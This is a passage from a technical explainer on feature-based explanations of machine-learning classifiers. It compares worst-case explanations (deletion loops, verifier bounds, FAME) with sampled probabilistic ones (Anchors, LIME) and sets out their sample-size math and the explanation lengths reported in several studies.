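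However, the result depends on the order. For the instance (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) of the five-feature model, the losses are 5, 1, 3, 2 and 1, and the slack is 3. The loop can free features as long as their losses add up to no more than 3, and four different orders give four different explanations.

| Order of deletion | Features freed | Explanation | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4 | {1, 3, 5} | 5 |
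| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 4 | {1, 2, 3} | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | {1, 2, 4, 5} | 5 |
| 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 5 | {1, 3, 4} | 6 |

Freeing feature 3 first uses up all the slack and leaves four features fixed. The last order frees the features with the smallest losses first, which gives the same set as the greedy rule.

The effect of the order can be large in practice. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass each feature through its own small neural network and add up the outputs. The losses add up as in a linear model, but finding the lowest output of each network requires a verifier, a solver specialised in neural networks. They narrowed down each minimum only until they could rank the losses, then searched for the smallest number of features that is enough. They compared these smallest explanations with those the deletion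 loop produced when it followed the feature list and when it followed an order based on how sensitive the output is to each feature. As in the other neural-network experiments described below, the free features could move only a limited distance from the instance's values.

| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Loop, list order | Loop, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 features; 36 s | 16.58; 635 s | 16.27; 637 s |
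| Credit | 3.76; 133 s | 12.42; 474 s | 3.82; 408 s |
| HELOC (home loans) | 5.59; 318 s | 15.60; 146 s | 9.45; 250 s |

A 16-feature explanation for Breast Cancer could easily lead a reader to conclude that the prediction depends on many measurements, although about four are enough on average. The sensitivity order almost closes the gap on Credit but hardly helps on Breast Cancer.

For most other models, features can't be sorted by a fixed loss, because how much one feature can weaken the prediction depends on which others are free. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing a good order is circular, since it requires knowing which features matter before the explanation exists.

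### Loose bounds and failed searches

The deletion loop needs a correct answer at every step, but exact solvers are often too slow for neural networks. Researchers can instead bound the score or search for counterexamples. A loose bound can make the loop keep a feature it could have freed, while a search that misses a counterexample can make it free a feature it should have kept.

If a lower bound on the score stays above the threshold, the true score does too, so the loop can safely free the feature. If the bound falls below the threshold, the loop keeps the feature, even though the true score may still be above the threshold. When it is, the explanation is valid but longer than necessary.

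In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) show this on a toy network with three inputs and two classes. They speed up the verifier by merging neurons, which makes the network smaller but its output less precise. Each row of the table shows the range of scores that the verifier calculates for each class.

| Fixed features | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 (predicted) | Result |
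|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | proved |
| 2, 3 | three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | proved |
| 3 | three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| 3 | two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | proved |

Feature 3 alone is enough, but a loop that used only the smallest network would also keep feature 2.

A search for counterexamples has the opposite weakness. Finding one shows that the feature must stay fixed, but the search can miss a counterexample that exists. A loop that then frees the feature can produce an explanation that is too short and false. In their study of additive models, Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier query with a test of 1,000 evenly spaced values, which can still miss a narrow dip in a feature's curve. On Credit, the average explanation shrank from 3.76 features to 2.67, and the time fell from 133 seconds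 to 5. But the verifier could confirm only 31 percent of these shorter explanations, and only 25 percent on HELOC.

The two methods work well together because each is reliable where the other is not. In the 2025 paper, Bassan and colleagues first use a heavily merged network to try to prove that a feature can be left free. If the proof fails, they run the input that seems to break the explanation through the original network. If the class changes, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, they split some of the merged neurons and try again.

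They tested this on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), common objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The average time per explanation fell from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for objects, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

Under a limit of 100 seconds per digit, merging too many or too few neurons gave longer explanations. Reducing the network to 10 percent of its neurons left 507 pixels fixed, because the bounds were too loose. Reducing it to 50 percent left 286 fixed, and reducing it to 90 percent left 373, probably because time ran out before the loop had tested every pixel. The combined method, which adjusts the network's size as it runs, left 204.

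### FAME

FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations), by Boumazouza and colleagues, applies the linear method to neural networks. For each rival class, it computes a linear function of the inputs that is never lower than the rival's lead over the predicted class. Each pixel's worst contribution to this function can then be found separately and added to the others. If the sum for a group of pixels keeps every rival's lead at or below zero, the whole group can be freed at once.

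Testing the pixels separately would not justify this. In the five-feature model, the instance (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) keeps its prediction if only feature 3 or only feature 4 is free. If both are free, the score can drop by 5, which is more than the slack of 3, so the prediction can change.

With two classes, freeing the pixels in order of rising loss gives the largest group that the bound allows. With ten classes, each of the nine rival classes has its own budget, and a pixel may use little of one and much of another. FAME chooses the pixel whose largest share of any budget is smallest. For example, it frees a pixel that uses 30 percent of one budget and 15 percent of another before one that uses 20 and 40 percent.

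The bound is very loose if all the pixels can change together. FAME therefore computes it for inputs in which only a limited number of pixels change besides those already free. After freeing a group of pixels, it recomputes the bound and searches for more pixels to free. An exact solver can then test the pixels that are still fixed.

The main experiments used four small networks, two for MNIST and two for GTSRB. The fully connected networks have two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the convolutional ones have two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of twenty neurons. The researchers compared FAME with VERIX+, an earlier program that speeds up the deletion loop by testing groups of features with an exact solver. The table gives the average number of fixed features and the average time.

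| Network | VERIX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280; 13.9 s | 225; 8.8 s | 224; 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160; 56.7 s | 122; 5.6 s | 114; 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313; 56.2 s | 333; 5.3 s | 333; 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338; 185.0 s | 322; 7.4 s | 322; 138.1 s |

On the convolutional traffic-sign network, the bounds alone gave a shorter explanation than VERIX+ in one twenty-fifth of the time. The exact stage that followed removed at most nine more features from the explanation on average, so the bounds had left few features that it could still free from that starting point.

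On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were 6 percent longer than VERIX+'s, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. Since VERIX+ and the full FAME procedure both aim for subset-minimal explanations, the difference probably comes from the order in which they free features. On the same network, a single round of freeing left an average of 243 features fixed, while repeated rounds left 333. This is hard to explain if both averages cover the same images, because later rounds can only free more features.

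The largest network in the study was ResNet-2B, a verifier benchmark with five convolutional layers that classifies CIFAR-10 images. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME, running on a data-centre graphics processor, finished on every image. One round freed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes per image. The full procedure adds a stage that can only free more pixels, yet its reported average is 241, so the two averages probably cover different images. Even an average of 476 leaves 548 pixels fixed, more than half of the image.

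ResNet-2B is tiny by current standards. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, and this limits every method that depends on verifiers.

### Models with few overlapping parts

Another option is to train models whose worst case is easier to find. In November 2026, Refaeli and colleagues tried two approaches on nine datasets, using neural additive models in which each part depends on one or two features. The bound-based approach adds up the parts' separate minima, as in tree-specific explanations, and finds the smallest set of features that passes this stricter test. The merging approach uses models with few overlaps and combines all parts that share a feature, directly or through other parts. The combined parts share no features, so the sum of their minima is the exact worst case.

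The table shows the average explanation length for three of the datasets, as a percentage of all features. The two loop figures in each cell come from list order and sensitivity order. The third and fifth columns differ because the two approaches used different models.

| Dataset | Bound-based | Loop on the same model | Merging | Loop on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25.7 | 45.2; 52.8 | 19.5 | 25.7; 23.7 |
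| COMPAS | 50.6 | 50.3; 39.9 | 19.7 | 31.5; 23.7 |
| HELOC | 38.4 | 72.0; 77.5 | 21.1 | 55.2; 62.3 |

Although the bound is stricter than necessary, it gave the shortest explanations on four of the nine datasets. A search over all sets can make up for a loose bound, while the loop stops at a subset-minimal set that depends on the order in which it tries features. The comparison may overstate the advantage of the new methods. On HELOC, the loop averaged almost exactly 3,600 seconds with the first type of model, which suggests that it often hit a one-hour limit before trying every feature.

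Merging gave the shortest explanations on all nine datasets, and its models' accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the others'. Merging works only while the combined parts remain small. On a bike-rental dataset, letting each part depend on up to four features raised the accuracy measure from 0.916 to 0.930. The method solved every instance with parts of two or three features but had much more difficulty finishing with parts of four.

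## What does an explanation built from samples guarantee?

Sampling requires only the ability to run the classifier, whereas a solver needs a logical description of the model and can take hours to explain one prediction of a neural network. A program holds the fixed features at the instance's values, draws values for the free ones and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The resulting explanation allows some exceptions, and the estimate of how common they are may be wrong because the draws may not represent the possible values of the free features.

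### Precision as a conditional probability

The precision of a set S is a conditional probability, in which the bar means "given that":

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S].

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, treat all points of the feature space as equally likely, so precision is the share of completions that leave the predicted class unchanged. Bassan and colleagues allow any distribution over the feature space.

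The condition after the bar matters when features depend on one another. Nearly everyone whose relationship status is "husband" is male, so a sample drawn under that condition will nearly always be male. A program that fixes "husband" and copies the other values from a random person will often produce a sample whose sex is female. The two procedures can therefore give different precisions for the same rule.

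Fixing one more feature can lower the precision. In the five-feature model, fixing features 1 and 3 gives a precision of 7/8. Fixing feature 5 as well leaves four completions, including the counterexample, so the precision drops to 3/4. A worst-case guarantee can't weaken in this way, because fixing a feature only removes completions.

With a precision threshold, the deletion loop aims for a set that would no longer meet the threshold if it lost any single feature, but the set might still meet it after losing several at once. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for linear models with independent binary features.

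### Same class or high average score?

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, compare two ways to judge a set of fixed features. The first, the same-decision probability, is the precision when the free features are drawn from the data distribution given the fixed ones. The second, the expected score, is the classifier's mean score over the same completions.

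A set can have a high expected score and still have many counterexamples. If a set has ten equally likely completions, the threshold for "yes" is 5, and one completion scores 60 while the other nine score 4, the mean is 9.6, but nine of the ten completions are counterexamples. If instead nine score 5 and one scores −50, the mean is −0.5, but the precision is 0.9. One extreme score can outweigh many others in the mean, while the precision depends only on which side of the threshold each score is on.

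The expected score does put a floor under the precision. Let p be the precision, T the threshold and U the highest score that any completion reaches. Completions that keep the "yes" score at most U, and the others score below T, so the mean is at most pU + (1 − p)T. Rearranging gives

p ≥ (mean − T) / (U − T).

For features 1 and 3 of the five-feature model, the mean is 6 and the highest score is 8, so the precision is at least (6 − 5)/(8 − 5) = 1/3. The true precision is 7/8. The lower bound is low whenever a few completions can score very high.

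Wang and colleagues nevertheless choose explanations by their expected score, partly because it is easier to compute exactly for several kinds of model. It also reflects the classifier's confidence, whereas precision counts a score just above the threshold the same as a near-certain one. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, they looked for the ten pixels with the highest expected score. With the pixels they found held fixed, the prediction stayed the same in 99 percent of draws on average, so the two measures often agree in practice.

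### How Anchors finds a rule

Anchors estimates precision directly, using variants of the instance drawn from what Ribeiro and colleagues call the perturbation distribution. For a table, it keeps the fixed values in a row and copies the rest from a dataset. It groups numeric values into ranges, so a rule may fix an age range, such as 28 to 37, instead of an exact age. For a sentence, it replaces free words with similar words of the same part of speech. For an image, it divides the picture into patches and covers the free patches with another picture.

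The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. The table shows how the search would proceed in the five-feature model if the program knew every precision exactly and all inputs were equally likely.

| Rule so far | Precision after adding one feature | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| empty | feature 1: 1/2; 2: 3/16; 3: 7/16; 4: 5/16; 5: 3/16 | {1} |
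| {1} | feature 2: 3/8; 3: 7/8; 4: 5/8; 5: 3/8 | {1, 3} |
| {1, 3} | feature 2: 3/4; 4: 1; 5: 3/4 | {1, 3, 4} |

The program can only estimate these precisions by sampling, and each sample requires one run of the classifier. It therefore treats the choice among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each rule is a machine, and each play tests whether the classifier gives one random variant the same prediction.

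The program maintains a lower and an upper bound on every candidate's precision. In each round, it draws one variant for the leader, which is the candidate with the highest estimated precision, and one for the rival with the highest upper bound, so poor candidates get few draws. It stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by at most a tolerance ε.

Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1. Features 1 and 3 differ by only 1/16 in the first step, which is less than ε, so the program could choose feature 3 first. It would probably still reach {1, 3} in the next step. The full method keeps the ten best rules at each step instead of one, to limit the effect of a poor early choice.

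A rule qualifies as an anchor when the lower bound on its precision exceeds the threshold of 0.95. If the threshold lies between the two bounds, the program draws more variants until it no longer does. Among the rules that qualify, the program selects the one with the greatest coverage, which is the probability that a random input meets the rule's conditions. In the example, {1, 3, 4} has a coverage of 1/8. A threshold of 0.85 would also admit {1, 3}, which has a coverage of 1/4.

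The search always ends, because a rule that fixes every feature has a precision of 1. Near a decision boundary, the search can return a rule that fixes most of the features. For one person in the Adult census data, the model gave a probability of 0.57 for a high salary, and the anchor fixed nine of the twelve features.

*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an earlier version of the method that looked for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage. The aims are similar, since adding a condition to a rule can only reduce its coverage.

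### LIME

LIME, which the same three researchers published in 2016, also runs the classifier on random variants of the instance. It fits a linear function to the results, giving nearby variants more weight. The explanation is a list of the function's coefficients, one for each feature used. It doesn't identify a set of features sufficient for the prediction, even with high probability.

For the five-feature model, a linear fit to the scores would recover the model's own weights, and a reader could work out the worst case from them. For a nonlinear model, the fitted weights describe the classifier only near the instance, and LIME doesn't give the range over which they apply. For example, "not" gets a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", but a reader who applied that weight to "not good" would expect the wrong effect.

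Ribeiro and colleagues tested the difference on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. In one task, the students predicted how a system would answer questions about an image, and they could say "I don't know". The table shows how often they made a prediction and how often those predictions were right.

| Explanation seen | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
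|---|---|---|
| none | 39.8% | 61.5% |
| one from LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% |
| one anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% |

The LIME explanation made the students more willing to answer but no more accurate. The students could see when the anchor applied, so they answered fewer questions with it and got most of those right. The study was small, and a well-chosen example could favor either method.

### Two probabilities in one guarantee

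The guarantee that Anchors aims for contains one probability inside another. If δ is the precision threshold and γ is the accepted chance of error, it reads

Pr[precision of S ≥ δ] ≥ 1 − γ.

The inner probability is over completions, and the outer one is over the draws used to estimate it. The two are easy to confuse because Ribeiro and colleagues set the chance of error at 0.05, which makes the confidence 0.95, the same as the precision threshold. At a precision of 0.95, one completion in twenty changes the class, while 95 percent confidence means that up to one run of the procedure in twenty may return a rule whose precision is below the threshold.

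More draws can improve the confidence but not the precision. Suppose a program accepts a rule when at least 95 percent of its draws keep the prediction. Features 1 and 3 should fail, since their precision is 0.875. The program wrongly accepts them 27 percent of the time with 20 draws and about 1 percent of the time with 100 draws.

Even a perfect estimate of precision can support a misleading explanation. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, studied the official Anchors software, which by default replaces each free word with a meaningless placeholder with probability 1/2. They used a classifier that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs five times and is free, all five copies are replaced with probability 1/32. The rule "good" therefore has a precision of 31/32, or about 0.97, and passes the threshold without "very". If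 "very" occurs four times, the precision is 15/16, or about 0.94, which is below the threshold, so the explanation needs both words.

Both probabilities also depend on the perturbation distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues report that anchors for nine models had average precisions between 93.4 and 99.7 percent on real test data from three datasets. Two of the nine averages were below 95 percent. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers the generated variants, not the test data.

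### How many draws does an estimate need?

Let p be the true precision and p̂ the share of n independent draws that keep the prediction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−2t²n).

To keep this chance at or below γ, it is enough that 2e^(−2t²n) ≤ γ. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives 2t²n ≥ ln(2/γ), so

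n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2t²).

For an error of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69. Dividing it by 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 gives 738 draws.

| Largest error t | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.025 | 2,952 | 4,239 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Halving the error takes four times as many draws, but increasing the confidence requires comparatively few more. The formula does not include the number of features, because a program estimates a share of the completions instead of searching through them. The program needs 738 draws whether the model has five features or a thousand.

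*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) adapts Anchors and gives 500 samples as an example. By the same formula, 500 samples leave an error of about 0.06 at 95 percent confidence. The paper warns that such estimates may miss counterexamples between the samples.

The error must also be subtracted from the threshold. If a program accepts every rule with an estimated precision of at least 0.95 and the error is 0.05, it guarantees a precision of only at least 0.90. Izza and colleagues state explicitly that their algorithm compares the estimate with the threshold and guarantees the threshold minus the error.

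The software company Seldon makes a similar allowance in the version of Anchors in its open-source library, Alibi. The code accepts a rule if the estimate reaches the threshold and the lower bound is above the threshold minus 0.05. For tables, the default threshold is 0.95 and the nominal confidence is 90 percent, so the lower bound only has to exceed 0.90. The 2018 paper requires the lower bound to exceed 0.95.

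A share near 1 varies less from sample to sample than a share near 1/2, and Anchors uses this to get a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. If 96 of 100 draws keep the prediction, this bound puts the precision above 0.90 at 90 percent confidence, while the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.85. Under Alibi's defaults, those 100 draws would be enough for the rule to pass.

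### When no draw fails

Even if every draw keeps the prediction, some completions may still be counterexamples. If a fraction r of completions are counterexamples, n independent draws miss all of them with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r for which this probability is at least 5 percent satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this gives r ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

If a hundred sampled completions include no counterexamples, then at 95 percent confidence, at most about 3 percent of all completions are counterexamples. With a thousand samples, the bound falls to about 0.3 percent. It never reaches zero, so sampling with this kind of bound can't establish a worst-case explanation.

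*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses the same calculation to certify what it calls "hard stability". Its sample size is ln γ / ln(1 − r), where γ is one minus the confidence level and r is the tolerated failure rate, which must be above zero. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent at 95 percent confidence takes 299 draws if none of them fails, whereas estimating an unknown rate to within 1 percentage point takes 18,445. The calculation still allows a failure rate of up to r, although the word "hard" may suggest that there are no exceptions.

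With features 1 and 3 fixed in the five-feature model, ten draws miss the one counterexample with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.26. It takes 23 draws to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Thirty free features with two values each give about 1.07 billion completions. If only one is a counterexample, a 95 percent chance of finding it takes about 3.2 billion uniform draws. Random draws repeat some completions and miss others, so checking each completion once would take a third as many runs and would be certain to find it. The 738 draws that are enough to estimate the precision have about one chance in 1.5 million of finding the counterexample. The estimate would still be very accurate, since the precision is 0.999999999.

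As an alternative to sampling, Izza and colleagues use an approximate model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a logical formula has, to within a chosen factor. They count the completions that keep the class. If they counted the counterexamples instead, the program could distinguish none from one, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Sampling can fail to make this distinction. But approximate counting again requires a logical description of the model.

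Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, distinguish a precision of 1 from anything less. They call an explanation informative if, on a finite random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction alone would allow. They prove that an anchor with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 is uninformative if the user knows only that the classifier is a decision tree, with no limit on its depth.

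The proof relies on the fact that a deep enough tree can enclose each input in any finite sample in a tiny region and assign it any class. The tree's predictions elsewhere can then be chosen so that the rule has exactly the stated precision. At a precision of 1, the predictions inside the rule's region can't be varied in this way, so the anchor is informative. An anchor with a lower precision is also informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth.

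This test is strict because it depends on which predictions are possible, regardless of how likely they are. A user who knows that a rule has a precision of 0.95 can still predict the class of a random input that meets the rule, and will be right 95 percent of the time. But the user can't conclude anything with certainty about any particular set of other inputs.

### Testing many candidate rules

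The sample sizes above apply to one rule chosen before the draws. A search tests many rules and picks one with a high estimated precision, which makes it more likely that the estimate is high by luck. Suppose twenty rules each have a true precision of 0.90, and a program tests each on 100 separate draws. Each rule has about a 6 percent chance of an estimated precision of 0.95 or more, and the chance that at least one of the twenty gets such an estimate is about 70 percent.

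The standard remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among the tests. If each of m tests has an error chance of at most γ/m, the chance of any error is at most γ. Each test then needs ln(2m/γ)/(2t²) draws, which grows slowly with m. For an estimation error t of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, the number of draws per test rises from 738 for a single rule to 1,953 for all 435 pairs of 30 features. Izza and colleagues divide the chance of error this way in their deletion loop, which runs one test per feature.

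Lopardo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to every possible rule at once. A document of b words has 2ᵇ possible rules, one for each set of words to fix. With n draws per rule, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than t is at most 2ᵇ⁺¹e^(−2t²n). For 30 words, 4,897 draws per rule are enough, but there are more than a billion rules, too many to test in practice, so Anchors has to search selectively.

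Error bounds also need correcting when a search tests many candidate rules or tests the same rule repeatedly. The bandit stage in Seldon's code widens its bounds to account for the number of candidates and rounds. The final check does not do this when the program keeps only one rule at each step, which is the default for tables. While the result is undecided, the final check also draws more batches and applies the same bound after each one, which gives a poor rule several chances to pass. Because the bound is cautious, the true error rate may still be below 10 percent, but the final check doesn't prove it.

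A simple solution is to finish the search, keep the chosen rule unchanged and estimate its precision again from fresh draws. Since the new draws played no part in the choice, 738 of them are enough to estimate the precision to within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, however many rules the search tried. If the rule fails and the program chooses another, checking the new rule counts as a further test.

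A bank that issues 10,000 explanations, each at 95 percent confidence, should expect up to about 500 to fall short of the stated precision. Even two anchors that meet their stated precision can apply to the same applicant and give opposite predictions, because the applicant can be an exception to one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found overlapping anchors with opposite predictions in every case it tested. Two worst-case explanations of the same classifier cannot conflict in this way, because the classifier would have to assign the applicant to both classes.

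## How much shorter is an explanation that allows exceptions?

The usual reason for allowing exceptions is to shorten the explanation. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) call size arguably the most visible drawback of worst-case explanations in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*. Their team includes Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who helped develop the worst-case approach.

Allowing exceptions never makes the smallest explanation longer, because a set of features with no counterexample has a precision of 1 and passes any threshold. It can make the explanation shorter, but not always. In the five-feature model, a threshold of 0.85 shortens the smallest explanation for the instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) by one feature, while a threshold of 0.95 leaves it the same length.

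### One feature or 251

The saving is far larger in the thousand-feature model of Subercaseaux and colleagues. Feature 1 has weight 1,000, each other feature has weight 1, and the model outputs "yes" if the score is at least 1,250. In the instance being explained, every feature is 1.

In the worst case, every free feature is 0, so the fixed features must add up to 1,250. Feature 1 must be among them, because the others total only 999. With feature 1 they need another 250, so the smallest worst-case explanation has 251 features. Any 250 of the other 999 features will do, which gives more than 10²⁴⁰ explanations of the same length.

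Now suppose that only feature 1 is fixed and a fair coin flip sets each of the others. Let X be the number of the others that are 1. The prediction is "yes" when X is at least 250. On average X is 499.5, so a "no" requires X to fall at least 250.5 below its average. As a share of the n = 999 flips, this is t = 250.5/999, or about 0.25. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality then gives

Pr[X ≤ 249] ≤ e^(−2t²n) ≈ e^(−125.6) < 10⁻⁵⁴.

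The precision is therefore well above the 0.999999 that Subercaseaux and colleagues state. The derivation in their extended version uses a looser inequality and contains arithmetic slips, but the conclusion holds. The other 250 features in the worst-case explanation reduce the chance of error by less than 10⁻⁵⁴.

This result depends on setting the other features by coin flips. If each of them is 1 only 20 percent of the time, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a "yes" below 0.7 percent. The exact binomial probability is about 6 in 100,000, so the same one-feature explanation almost never holds. The table shows how many features an explanation needs for a precision of 0.95 at different chances of a feature being 1.

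| Chance that each other feature is 1 | Precision of feature 1 alone | Features needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | above 1 − 10⁻⁵⁴ | 1 |
| 1/4 | about 0.5 | about 30 |
| 1/5 | about 0.00006 | about 88 |
| 1/10 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | about 183 |

The worst-case explanation has 251 features in every row. Allowing exceptions shortens it in every row, by anywhere from fewer than 70 features to 250.

Part of the length also comes from the format, which is a list of fixed features. The exact condition for a "yes" in this model is "feature 1 is 1, and so are at least 250 of the others". That condition is short and has no exceptions, but it can't be written as a list of fixed features.

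### Small changes in the threshold

Subercaseaux and colleagues generalise the example. Let MIN(δ) be the number of features in the smallest explanation with a precision of at least δ, when all completions are equally likely. For any δ between 0 and 1, any increase ε that keeps δ + ε at or below 1, and any γ above 0, they prove that there are linear models with d features, and instances of them, for which

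MIN(δ + ε) / MIN(δ) = Ω(d^(1/2 − γ)).

The symbol Ω means "grows at least as fast as". In these models, a slightly higher precision lengthens the explanation by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

Raising the decision threshold of the thousand-feature model from 1,250 to 1,500 shows where the square root comes from. If only feature 1 is fixed, a "yes" needs at least 500 of the other 999 features to be 1, which has probability exactly 1/2. Fixing k more features at 1 raises the average number of 1s among those 999 by k/2. That number typically varies by about half the square root of 999, or 16, so k has to be comparable to 16 before the precision changes much.

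| Required precision | Features needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 52 |
| 0.99 | 72 |
| 1 | 501 |

In a model of the same form with 100,000 features, a precision of 0.50 still requires only one feature, but 0.60 requires about 80. In the smaller model, raising precision from 0.95 to 0.99 requires 20 more features, and raising it from 0.99 to 1, which allows no exceptions, requires another 429.

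The theorem proves that such models exist, but not how common they are. Subercaseaux and colleagues use it to argue for a flexible threshold. They expect that a bank customer would not care whether an explanation holds for 95 or 94.9997 percent of similar applicants, and would care more about extra features. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence from users. They also note that the bank may need a strict threshold, because overstating the precision could mislead customers and cause legal trouble.

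### Early measurements on trained models

In 2021, Wang and colleagues compared the lengths of worst-case and average-case explanations for a boosted-tree classifier on the Adult census dataset. They removed three features, leaving eleven, so they could find the smallest worst-case explanations by brute force. For the average-case explanations, they fixed the number of features and searched for the set of that size with the highest expected score. They measured precision under a distribution learned from the data. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for precision.

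| Explanation | Features | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 4.30 | 1 |
| Highest expected score, limit of 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 ± 0.19 |
| Highest expected score, limit of 2 | 2.00 | 0.95 ± 0.08 |
| Highest expected score, limit of 3 | 2.99 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| Highest expected score, limit of 4 | 3.96 | 0.99 ± 0.03 |
| Anchors | 2.02 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |

Two-feature explanations are less than half as long as those averaging 4.30 features, but their precision of 0.95 is an average over instances. Some of them must have a precision below 0.9, because the standard deviation is 0.08 and precision can't exceed 1. Anchors did better with almost the same average length, probably because it fixes more features for difficult instances and fewer for easy ones.

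Wang and colleagues' experiment on handwritten 3s and 5s had no worst-case explanations for comparison. They ran Anchors with a precision threshold of 0.95 on 50 images, then estimated each anchor's precision from 10,000 images drawn from the learned distribution with the anchor's pixels held fixed. The average precision was 0.66.

Length accounts for only part of the shortfall. When Wang and colleagues used expected score to choose as many pixels for each image as Anchors had, precision rose to 0.86, compared with 0.99 for ten pixels. Anchors had tested its rules on variants from its own perturbation distribution, and pixels that passed that test were often insufficient under the learned distribution. An explanation may be short because the program tested it on the wrong inputs.

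Bounia and Koriche (2023), in *Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization*, limited the length of explanations and measured how precise they remained. They started with all the features that a decision tree tests on the instance's path, which guarantee the prediction but may include unnecessary ones, and kept at most seven. They treated every combination of answers to the tree's yes-or-no tests as equally likely. On COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, one of their algorithms cut the average from 10.95 features to 5.68 and kept a precision of 0.97. On Spambase, the email dataset, it cut the average from 16.09 to 6.87, and the precision fell to 0.76. For telling handwritten 4s from 9s, it cut the average from 15.57 to 6.97, and the precision fell to 0.63.

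Some of their other figures are hard to explain. On a glass dataset, the average path had 5.38 features, within the limit of seven, yet the reported explanations averaged 2.14 features and a precision of 0.74. Keeping the whole path would have given a precision of 1. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how much precision is lost by limiting explanations to seven features.

### A comparison on ten datasets

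In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (March 2026), Fernandes and Rocha compared worst-case explanations with Anchors on ten datasets. Their classifiers were linear models that abstain when the score is too close to the decision boundary. An explanation of a "yes" or "no" must therefore keep the score out of the abstention range, which can take more features than keeping it on the right side of the boundary. They computed smallest explanations with the greedy rule and subset-minimal ones with an older program, and ran Anchors with a threshold of 0.95. The table gives average explanation lengths for inputs on which the model did not abstain.

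| Dataset (features) | Smallest worst-case | Subset-minimal worst-case | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote (4) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.37 |
| Vertebral Column (6) | 4.34 | 4.41 | 2.03 |
| Pima Indians (8) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 2.49 |
| Heart Disease (13) | 7.15 | 7.44 | 2.63 |
| Credit Card (29) | 15.76 | 20.33 | 0.19 |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.05 |
| Covertype (54) | 20.06 | 22.64 | 4.47 |
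| Spambase (57) | 28.20 | 30.19 | 1.24 |
| Sonar (60) | 42.33 | 52.44 | 2.72 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 (784) | 253.2 | 361.3 | 0.16 |

On the four datasets with at most 13 features, worst-case explanations are about two to three times as long as the anchors. On Covertype, Spambase and Sonar they are 4 to 23 times as long, which fits Wang and colleagues' expectation that the gap would widen with more features. Some of the reported length of worst-case explanations comes from the search, since subset-minimal explanations of MNIST images have 108 more pixels than the smallest ones.

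The smallest average-case explanation is never longer than the smallest worst-case one. The longer anchors on Breast Cancer don't contradict this rule, because Anchors doesn't always find the smallest explanation. It also fixes a numeric feature to a range, whereas these worst-case explanations fix the exact value, so an anchor may need an extra feature to compensate for the weaker condition.

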